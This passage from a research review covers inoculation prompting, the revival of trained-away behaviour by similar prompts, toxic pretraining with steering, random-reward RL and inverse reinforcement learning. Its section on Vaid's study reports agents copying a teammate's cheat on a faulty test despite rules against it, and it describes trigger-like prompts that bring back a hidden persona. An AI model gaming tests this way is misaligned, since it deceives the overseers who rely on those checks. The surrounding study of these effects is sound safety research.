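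Telling the model which examples are bad probably does not explain the whole effect. Tan and colleagues tested a dummy prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the faulty code, and it gave no protection. Riché, Tan and colleagues then used no request at all. They trained a small add-on to the model's weights to produce only the bad behavior, attached it while a second add-on learned from the mixed data, and then discarded the first. This worked even for behaviors that no prompt could bring out, including hate speech that the model refused to write and a cipher it had not learned. Inoculation prompting, which requests the bad behavior during training, failed in those cases. The bad behavior apparently has to be present during training, and a request is one way to produce it.

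### Behavior that comes back

A model trained with such a request can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When training included no request, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time on questions in the same format as the 90 examples. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training lowered this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. But when prompts after training included that sentence, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

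Other sentences also brought the character back, including the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so too, at rates between 0 and 90 percent depending on the training run. With a second, differently worded request, only very close variants brought the character back.

Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when the training responses came from the model itself. They asked GPT-4.1 and another model to write obviously wrong trivia answers, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set. When given the same request with other questions, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6 percent after training on the other model's. After training on its own text, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. This fits the explanation of Tan and colleagues, because a model has less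 to learn from text it would write anyway. Training on its own text did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

Developers can't easily tell from a prompt's wording whether it will bring back bad behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produce in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that produced activity more like that of the training request brought back more of the bad behavior, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. Developers could use it to choose prompts for testing, although the finding is only a correlation.

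The method can also make a model more likely to comply with bad requests. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. This is a drawback for a public chatbot, because users can write such requests themselves.

### Leaving a few clean examples unmarked

Asking for an unwanted trait in the training prompts can remove good behavior along with the bad. When Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful answers in French and asked for playfulness in every prompt, the finished model also lost most of its tendency to answer in French. Wording the request in thousands of different ways restored the French and increased playfulness only slightly, but in most of their other tests, rewording restored the unwanted trait too.

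In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found a better remedy. They assumed that trainers can identify a small share of the data, 5 percent in the main tests, as free of the fault. These clean examples get varied ordinary prompts and are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training data. The other examples get the request. In six tests with different models and faults, including dangerous medical advice, this method reduced the fault under ordinary prompts and, on average, kept more of the wanted behavior than putting the request on every example did.

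Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because the results were worse when the same examples were repeated equally often but the request was added to all of them. The clean examples also had to show the wanted behavior. When the goal was French without capitals and the clean answers were in plain English, the model wrote hardly any French.

Trainers do not have to sort the whole data set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that adding the request to clean examples did little harm, but bad examples left unmarked brought the fault back. It is therefore safest to leave an example unmarked only when it is almost certainly good. For the clinicians' answers, trainers could check a few dozen carefully, leave the good ones unmarked, and add a request for the usual confusion to everything else.

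### Toxic text before fine-tuning

Unmarked bad examples can be useful if labels are supplied later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One technique, steering, uses text that people have labeled toxic or harmless to find how the model's internal activity differs between the two, then shifts that activity toward the harmless pattern as the model writes.

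The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on text that was 10 percent toxic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

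The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the clean model when neither was treated, but less toxic under every treatment. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between treatments with similar side effects. Weak steering of the model that had seen toxic text gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model (16.3 against 19.8) and harmed prediction much less.

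Li and colleagues think that training a model on more toxic text makes it represent toxicity more distinctly, so trainers can remove the toxicity without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of such models recognized toxic text about 1 percentage point more accurately. Steering helped most when 10 percent of the training text was toxic, and helped less above that share. The models had 1 billion parameters and the toxic text came from an unusually extreme source, so the best share for a large model could be quite different.

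For comparison, Li and colleagues included an older method that begins every pretraining text with a statement that it is or is not toxic. When the model is used, the prompt begins with the statement for non-toxic text. This method scored 19.0 on the test in the table but 30.1 on a second test, only slightly better than the 31.2 of a model trained on clean text without labels. As in Enkhbayar's experiment, the labels were part of the text, but here good examples had their own label, which a user could include in the prompt.

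### Copying a rejected cheat

A bad example can also mislead a model that reads it during a task rather than training on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated too.

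Marking bad examples as rejected gave limited protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed an example's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows an agent that cheating is allowed and gives it a method that works. Labeling the cheat "rejected" removes the permission, but the agent can still read the method. The label was also ambiguous in the ordinary team record, because honest code failed the faulty test and was marked "rejected" too.

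More specific warnings helped more. When a chat message from an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. A note in the record above the honest agent's own code changed almost nothing (78 against 81 out of 84), but in that setup the cheat was marked "accepted", and even chat warnings worked poorly after an acceptance. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

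### Moving the same words around

Enkhbayar's warnings against the code were in the text that the model learned to write, whereas the October 2025 requests for the fault were in the prompt.

Whether the statement is in the prompt probably matters more than whether it is phrased as a request. One prompt that worked for Tan and colleagues only said that the model's code "often has a subtle error of some sort", which is close to a warning. A description can therefore work in place of a request, provided it is in the prompt and makes the bad response less surprising. An instruction *not* to write insecure code, followed by insecure code, should have the opposite effect, because it makes the response more surprising and trains the model to disobey.

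Unmarked good examples seem to help only if they answer the same kinds of request as the bad ones. Enkhbayar's data included clean code, yet every output had a warning. The mixture formula predicts that some outputs would have had no warning if the clean code had answered similar requests.

To separate these causes, researchers could train models on one set of insecure solutions with the mark in three positions: in the prompt, in the response, and in the response but excluded from the loss. In each position, they would try a warning that the code is insecure, a request for insecure code, and an irrelevant sentence, both without clean examples and with 5 percent clean answers to the same kinds of request. Each of these 18 conditions would need several runs and at least one large model. The researchers would then count insecure code under plain prompts and under prompts that resemble the mark.

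If warnings in the prompt worked as well as requests, trainers could describe bad examples truthfully instead of asking the model to behave maliciously. If only requests worked, the approval expressed in a request would matter, and trainers would have to accept some risk that users could bring the bad behavior back by asking for it.

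## How much the result depends on what the model already knows

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues) reported that one model improved at mathematics almost as much when a coin toss decided each reward as when the rewards were accurate. Youden's J is zero for coin-toss rewards, so by the theory of random errors the model should neither improve nor get worse. Researchers have since debated whether such training teaches a model anything or only brings out abilities it already has. The same doubt applies to training on wrong attempts alone, which tells a model what to avoid without ever showing it a right answer.

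### Gains from coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a common answer labeled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
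| It puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang later found that many of the "wrong" labels in this work were right, so the result from rewarding attempts by coin toss is harder to explain than the result from wrong labels. Most of the attempts rewarded by coin toss may have been correct, but that doesn't explain the result. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so attempts that lose the coin toss are penalized, and if most rewarded attempts are correct, most penalized ones are too.

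Other model families gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training with random rewards, it did this in 65 percent of answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9 percent of the answers with code and 28.0 percent of those without. After the training, 95.6 percent of its answers contained code. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised its score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

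A model can get much of the same benefit without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, but a similar reward ruined the arithmetic of the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. So the effect of a bad reward depends on whether the habit it encourages helps that model.

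Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers with code, rewarding boxed answers no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but rewarding "wrong" answers still did.

### Clipping in the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues suggested that the random rewards have an effect because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. For each token, the algorithm compares the new probability with the old one. Once their ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores any reward that would push the ratio further out.

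Inside the range, random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. Below the range only upward pushes take effect, and above it only downward ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the two corrections roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so only the upward correction ever applies. Training therefore tends to raise the probability of tokens the model already favors.

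When the researchers disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. But unclipped runs varied greatly, and some improved by chance. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open, while the abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives clipping as the explanation.

### Questions the model had seen before

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization*: random rewards may have helped Qwen recall answers it had already seen. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. On a newer set of problems, it completed none word for word and answered 2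 percent correctly. Qwen had therefore almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining.

They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps each and trained the model on those. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

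Wu and colleagues concluded that leaked questions, rather than mathematical skill, explain the gains. But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. One has the answer 8586.00036544592, which requires long exact calculation more than the methods of school mathematics. A model could have unused skill in those methods but not in long calculation.

They also found that much of the gain came from adapting to the prompt's format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat format, and most of the apparent improvement from training only raised its score to that level. They take this as a sign of recall rather than new mathematical skill. In their review of such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt.

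### Stronger models and memorized answers

In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived a limit on the effect of clipping and found it too small to be a useful signal. Clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that doesn't guarantee better ones. They also reported that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and leaked questions in Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain those gains.

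One hypothesis is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and a fair coin flip decides whether each one earns a reward. If seven attempts are right, at most one wrong attempt can earn a reward. If only two are right, three wrong attempts earn one on average. This explains why a strong model might lose less than a weak one, but it is less clear why a strong model would gain.

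Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the model before and after training on misleading rewards. During training with rewards for incorrect answers, the model became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both predictions got worse. They also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, layer by layer, to see where this restored the trained model's accuracy. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain units in these layers raised or lowered the gains on leaked questions.

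This is good evidence that Qwen recalls some answers, but weaker evidence that recall explains the whole gain. For the internal tests, Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion. Copying activity from earlier layers also restored much of the accuracy, so it is uncertain where in the model the recall happens. The model also improved slightly on new problems, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned a better answer format or made more use of existing skills.

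Gupta and Joshi surveyed this dispute in October 2026 and called it unresolved, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They did find agreement that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark released before the model.

### Two learners with the same attempts and rewards

A strong model differs from a weak one in the attempts it produces and in how it responds to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by training different learners on identical attempts. The learners were two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had been trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected text, including school mathematics problems, in a stage called mid-training.

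The task was to solve newly generated word problems, such as working out the change from a purchase. Each checkpoint wrote four attempts at each of 500 problems, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin flip. Both checkpoints then trained on the same attempts with the same rewards. The researchers repeated this 16 times.

| Source of the attempts | Learner | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy in the best run |
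|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of attempts. The number of wrong attempts rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot explain the difference. This training used no clipping and the problems were new, so a model can gain without clipping or recalled answers. But the later checkpoint had practiced similar problems, so it may have used a familiar method.

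When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's attempts, its best run reached 80 percent, but nine of its 16 runs ended below the starting score. The median was 11.5 percent, 2 points below the start. Without the best run, the average gain would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5. Only one of the six planned statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In that comparison, both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's attempts, and the later checkpoint's score changed more than the earlier one's, in either direction.

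The starting scores are also doubtful. The earlier checkpoint often answered a problem and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take the answer from the second problem. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before a new question, the earlier checkpoint scored 41.5 percent before training and the later one scored 14.5 percent. By this measure, training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8 or 21.2 percent, depending on the attempts, and raised the later one's to about 39 percent. So the checkpoint that improved was the one that started out less accurate, which fits poorly with the idea that random rewards help stronger models. But the researchers had not validated this scoring rule and used it only as a check.

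### Why coin tosses change a model at all

Mao and colleagues prove that, for a given set of attempts, the average of GRPO's basic update under coin-toss rewards is zero, because swapping heads and tails in a group reverses every advantage and the two outcomes are equally likely. But a single training run uses only one sequence of tosses, so the model still moves in some direction. Where it can end up depends on the prompts and the behavior it already produces, because these determine what can be reinforced by chance.

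To see how much the prompts mattered, the researchers trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on five kinds of prompt, then tested it on real word problems. Four of the five kinds included the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Before this training, the checkpoint scored 20.5 percent on the word problems.

| Training prompts | Runs | Average final accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that fell to 5% or less | Best run |
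|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 | 78.0% |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 | 55.5% |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 | 86.5% |
| Random tokens with the math instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 | 68.5% |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 | 23.0% |

With random tokens alone, the model's accuracy hardly changed. Adding the instruction produced some large gains but a greater number of large losses, even though there was no problem to solve, and average accuracy fell by 3 points. The instruction apparently prompted mathematical behavior, which the random updates could strengthen or damage. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect, because the researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the prompts without an instruction.

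With random tokens and the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by 6.6 points and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8.9. Four of Qwen's eight runs gained more than 10 points, as did one of Llama's. Mao and colleagues describe work by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but had little effect or made it worse when the prompts were general conversations.

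### Three stages of response to training

Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how far training can improve a model from its current state. For a checkpoint $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, they define it as

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is an allowed training procedure, $U$ is the randomness in a run, and $J$ is the trained model's performance. The definition takes the average over runs and then the best procedure. Many of the published graphs instead show the best run, which somebody can identify only by checking the answers. That choice brings back some of the information that the random rewards left out. Choosing one of eight runs can add up to three bits, and even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

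They measured the response to correct and random rewards at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 and found three stages on the word problems.

- In the *dormant* stage, neither kind of reward helps. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- In the *receptive* stage, only correct rewards help much. At the end of pretraining, they raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.
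- In the *autodidactic* (self-taught) stage, random rewards can help too. Early in mid-training, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, with four of eight runs ending between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

Despite its name, the third stage is not very stable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50 percent accuracy in at least one test during training, but only 15 finished at or above that level. All 15 fell below 50 percent when scoring required the answer format specified in the prompt.

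Correct rewards were far more dependable than random ones. At the checkpoint where random rewards worked best, all four runs with correct rewards ended at 98.5 percent or higher. In an earlier set of experiments, runs used correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. One of these runs reached 90.5 percent at step 100 but ended at 3.0 percent, so random rewards can also undo what a model learned from correct ones.

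A model's current score doesn't show which stage it is in. Two pretraining checkpoints each scored 3.5 percent, but in their best runs with correct rewards, the earlier one reached 8.5 percent and the later one 55 percent. The later checkpoint had apparently gained something useful that did not yet show in its answers. This supports the view that training often brings out existing abilities. With random rewards, though, success depends largely on luck, and trainers need correct answers to find out which runs succeeded.

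### Training on wrong attempts alone

Labels that mark wrong attempts as wrong carry true information, unlike labels assigned by coin toss. But each one rules out only one answer, and the model's existing probabilities determine which of the many others replaces it.

Suppose a model chooses among several answers, where answer $v$ has a score $z_v$ and a probability $\pi_v$ proportional to $\exp(z_v)$. If it samples a wrong answer $w$ and gets a reward of −1, training raises $-\log \pi_w$. The slopes are

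$$\frac{\partial(-\log \pi_w)}{\partial z_w} = -(1-\pi_w), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log \pi_w)}{\partial z_v} = \pi_v \quad \text{for } v \neq w.$$

The wrong answer's score falls, and each other answer's score rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most.

The table shows one training step of size 1 after a model answers "90 percent" to the disease question from the first section. It compares a model that often finds the right answer with one that hardly ever does.

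| Answer | Familiar task, before | Familiar task, after | Unfamiliar task, before | Unfamiliar task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 50% | 30% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 percent (correct) | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 37 percent | 10% | 11% | 49% | 72% |

Most of the lost probability moves to the right answer on the familiar task, but to another wrong answer on the unfamiliar one. There, the right answer becomes slightly less likely even though the label was accurate.

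With more attempts, the model will eventually try "37 percent" and receive a penalty for that too. If $\pi_c$ is the probability of the right answer, that answer's score rises by an average of $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$ per attempt. This is 0.24 on the familiar task and about 0.01 on the unfamiliar one. If the model never gives the right answer, the average increase is zero.

Rewarding only right attempts and penalizing only wrong ones produce exactly the same average push, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But in individual steps, rewarding right attempts gives rare, large pushes toward the right answer, while penalizing wrong ones gives frequent, tiny pushes toward it, along with large shifts among the wrong answers. A neural network uses the same parameters for many answers, so those shifts could outweigh the tiny pushes when right answers are rare.

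In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (June 2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Only penalizing wrong attempts improved on the original models whether they had one attempt at each problem or as many as 256, and it often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Only rewarding right attempts raised the chance of success on the first attempt but lowered it over many attempts, because the answers became less varied.

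Both models were already good at mathematics, so for most wrong answers, a good alternative was almost as likely. *Mirage or Method?* examined this condition in August 2025 and found that training on wrong attempts alone works well when the model can already solve many of the problems within several attempts. On tasks where the model starts out weak, such training helps little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still works. This is what we would expect from the gradient if scattered updates are the problem.

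### Prohibitions as a basis for alignment

In March 2026, the success of negative training was used to argue that prohibitions are a better basis than preferences for aligning models in general. The idea has some appeal, since people who disagree about the best medical advice may still agree that a tenfold overdose is wrong. A preference between two poor answers can also teach a model irrelevant differences, as happened with sycophancy in Olmo 3.

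The findings on wrong attempts suggest that prohibitions work best when the model can already produce a good alternative. A model that can already give correct pediatric doses will probably replace a forbidden overdose with one. A model that can't may replace it with a different wrong dose, which trainers would also have to forbid. Preference pairs have a similar weakness, because DPO can also move probability to responses that appear in neither half of a pair, but each pair at least includes a response that the trainers consider better.

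Trainers may only want a prohibition to keep a model from the worst actions, and declining to act is often an acceptable alternative that models already know. Negative signals could be enough for that purpose even in an unfamiliar field, so the evidence from mathematics doesn't refute the argument. Negative signals are less useful for teaching a model what to do when somebody has to act.

### Testing whether a model learned something new

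The dispute has lasted partly because the experiments measured final accuracy on problems that the original model could sometimes solve. A better test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo, so that researchers could check whether it had seen the problems. They would give the original model 1,000 attempts at each of many new problems, using the best prompt they could find, and set aside the problems it never solved. Separate copies of the model would then train on the remaining problems, some with correct rewards, some with rewards decided by coin toss, some with only right attempts and some with only wrong attempts. The researchers would run each method at least 30 times and report the average across all runs.

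Success on the reserved problems would be evidence that a method had taught the model something, or at least led it to combine its skills in a new way. If training on wrong attempts solved as many of these problems as training with correct rewards, then negative signals would do more than help the model choose among answers it could already produce. If it improved results only on the easier problems, trainers could still use it to improve a capable model, but they would need good examples or correct rewards to teach it anything new.

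A similar experiment could test prohibitions in medical advice, using questions from specialties the model knows well and others it barely knows. Doctors would have to score harm and usefulness separately, because a model could avoid breaking any prohibition by refusing every question.

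## Whether human errors can be separated from human values

A woman who smokes every evening may enjoy smoking more than she minds the risk, or she may want to stop but be unable to. Her behavior fits both explanations, but a machine trying to help her would buy cigarettes in the first case and hide them in the second. Methods that learn from human mistakes usually assume a model of how people err, such as the Boltzmann-rational model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could infer a person's values and errors together from behavior, without such an assumption, and proved that behavior alone never determines them.

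### Many explanations for the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function $R$, which represents the person's values, and a "planner" $p$, which turns those values into actions and reflects the person's skill, habits and biases. The resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$ gives the person's action in every possible situation. In their argument, the machine is given this entire policy, so watching the person for longer can't help. It only has to find the right pair $(p, R)$.

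Several pairs produce the smoker's behavior.

| Her values | Her way of choosing |
|---|---|
| Health matters more than cigarettes | Often gives in to cravings |
| Everything she does is exactly what she wants | Always picks the best option |
| Everything she does is the opposite of what she wants | Always picks the worst option |
| She wants nothing | Follows fixed rules, whatever her values |

The third row is the second with both parts reversed. The same trick works on any pair. Define the reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

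$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person who pursues some values and one who works against the opposite values act alike. The fourth row is even more damaging. A planner that ignores values altogether fits any reward function, so the smoker's behavior can't rule out a single one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show what this could cost. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

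Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, and show in four steps why this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits the behavior can generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair: $K(\pi) \leq K(p,R) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant.
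2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy back into a silly pair. For example, the reward is 1 for whatever the woman would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. So $K(\text{silly pair}) \leq K(\pi) + c$.
3. Together, these put the silly pair within $2c$ of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs in the true pair takes only a few more characters. Her true values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

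They also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones. It would have to include, for instance, the reason an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the fourth step doesn't depend on it.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but they would need to know the true pair already.

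One objection is that the same reasoning would make physics impossible, which nobody believes. Physicists explain what a system does by a law and a starting state, and a "law" that simply lists everything that happened is about as simple as the real law with the real starting state. But physicists can set up a new starting state and see which law predicts the result. The machine already predicts what the smoker will do in every situation. The remaining explanations differ over what would be good for her, and observing her behavior can't show which is right.

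### Assumptions that single out a person's values

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that they can't have learned these from behavior alone. A machine would also need some of these assumptions to tell a person's values from their mistakes.

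One option is to assume that people choose well in easy cases. If a thirsty person takes water instead of sand, we can assume they wanted the water. This rules out the reversed pair. Economists use a more exact version, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose someone faces 100 situations with four actions in each. The probabilities of the four actions sum to 1, so behavior supplies three independent numbers per situation, or 300 in total, but there are 400 unknown rewards. If the economist knows the reward of one "anchor action" in each situation, such as doing nothing, 300 unknowns remain. The economist must also know how the person discounts the future and what they expect each action to lead to. But the model can fit the behavior perfectly even if an assumed reward is wrong.

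On tasks with known answers, a machine can make the reverse inference. It knows what people are trying to achieve, so it can learn from their behavior how they go wrong. We can recognize the clinicians' "90 percent" as a confusion only because we know the question and its right answer. A machine could then look for the same confusion where it doesn't know the answer, but this works only if people make the same kinds of error on both sets of tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from several similar tasks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong and colleagues.

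The simplest approach is to ask people what they value. If the smoker says she wants to stop, most people would believe her. Formally, though, her statement is just another action, and someone with the opposite values who always acted against them would say the same thing. Inferring her values from the statement therefore requires assuming that she is sincere and that she knows what she wants. The second assumption is sometimes doubtful, because even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

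A machine might also examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and matches his bet, either because her cards suggest she will win and she wants the money, or because his confidence suggests she will lose and she wants to flatter him. These two goals are opposites. If we could read her reasoning and saw that she estimated her chances from her cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which part of her brain represents the cards, and we would have to make assumptions to find out.

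### When a slightly wrong model of people is good enough

No assumption about human error will be exactly right. Hong and colleagues gave a fairly hopeful account of this problem, in which better models of people lead to better estimates of their values. Two papers from Oxford give a more pessimistic account.

The first paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), examines when a learner with the wrong model of how a person chooses still correctly identifies the best behavior. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality does so if the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation, regardless of the exact pattern of mistakes. The clinicians would break this condition if "90 percent" was their most common answer. To learn how a person ranks every possible course of action, the learner needs a model that is correct except for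 the rationality coefficient $\beta$. A learner that assumes people always choose perfectly can't tolerate any error in its model.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor $\gamma$, the number that says how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a choice brings 900 points now and costs 1,000 points one step later. For a person with $\gamma = 0.9$, these cancel exactly, and a bonus of 1 point is enough to make the choice worthwhile. A learner that knows about both payments but assumes $\gamma = 0.91$ calculates

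$$900 - 0.91 \times 1000 = -10.$$

When the person makes the choice anyway, the learner infers that the bonus is worth at least 10 points. Larger payments would increase the error, no matter how close the two discount factors were.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in $\gamma$, or about what actions lead to, can lead the learner to a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the ordinary distance between two sets of numbers. Doubling every reward changes these numbers a lot without changing what the person prefers, while flipping the signs of very small rewards barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference.

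The results are less contradictory than they look. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner had to find only one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it couldn't produce huge rewards that cancel each other. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, and they note that a narrower choice might avoid some of the failures. A slightly wrong model of people is therefore much safer when trainers already know roughly what form the values take.

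Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in measuring behavior can lead to a completely wrong reward function under any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward. One reason is that some preferences are very weak. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time, a slight mismeasurement can reverse the inferred preference. Their measure counts this as the largest possible error because it ignores the strength of a preference. But serving this person coffee would do little harm, so the problem may be less serious in practice than the theorem suggests.

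A chatbot's reward model is very flexible, so trainers can't rely on having only one number to find. But comparing two finished answers involves no later steps, so errors about discounting don't arise. The main difficulty is that people make mistakes in judging the answers.

### Annotator mistakes that depend on the content

In *When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues assume that annotators first form a correct preference and that some labels are then flipped. Their version of DPO uses a separate flip rate for each pair of responses, because annotators' mistakes can depend on what they are reading. A small model estimates this rate from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the language model prefers one of them. Training alternates between the two models.

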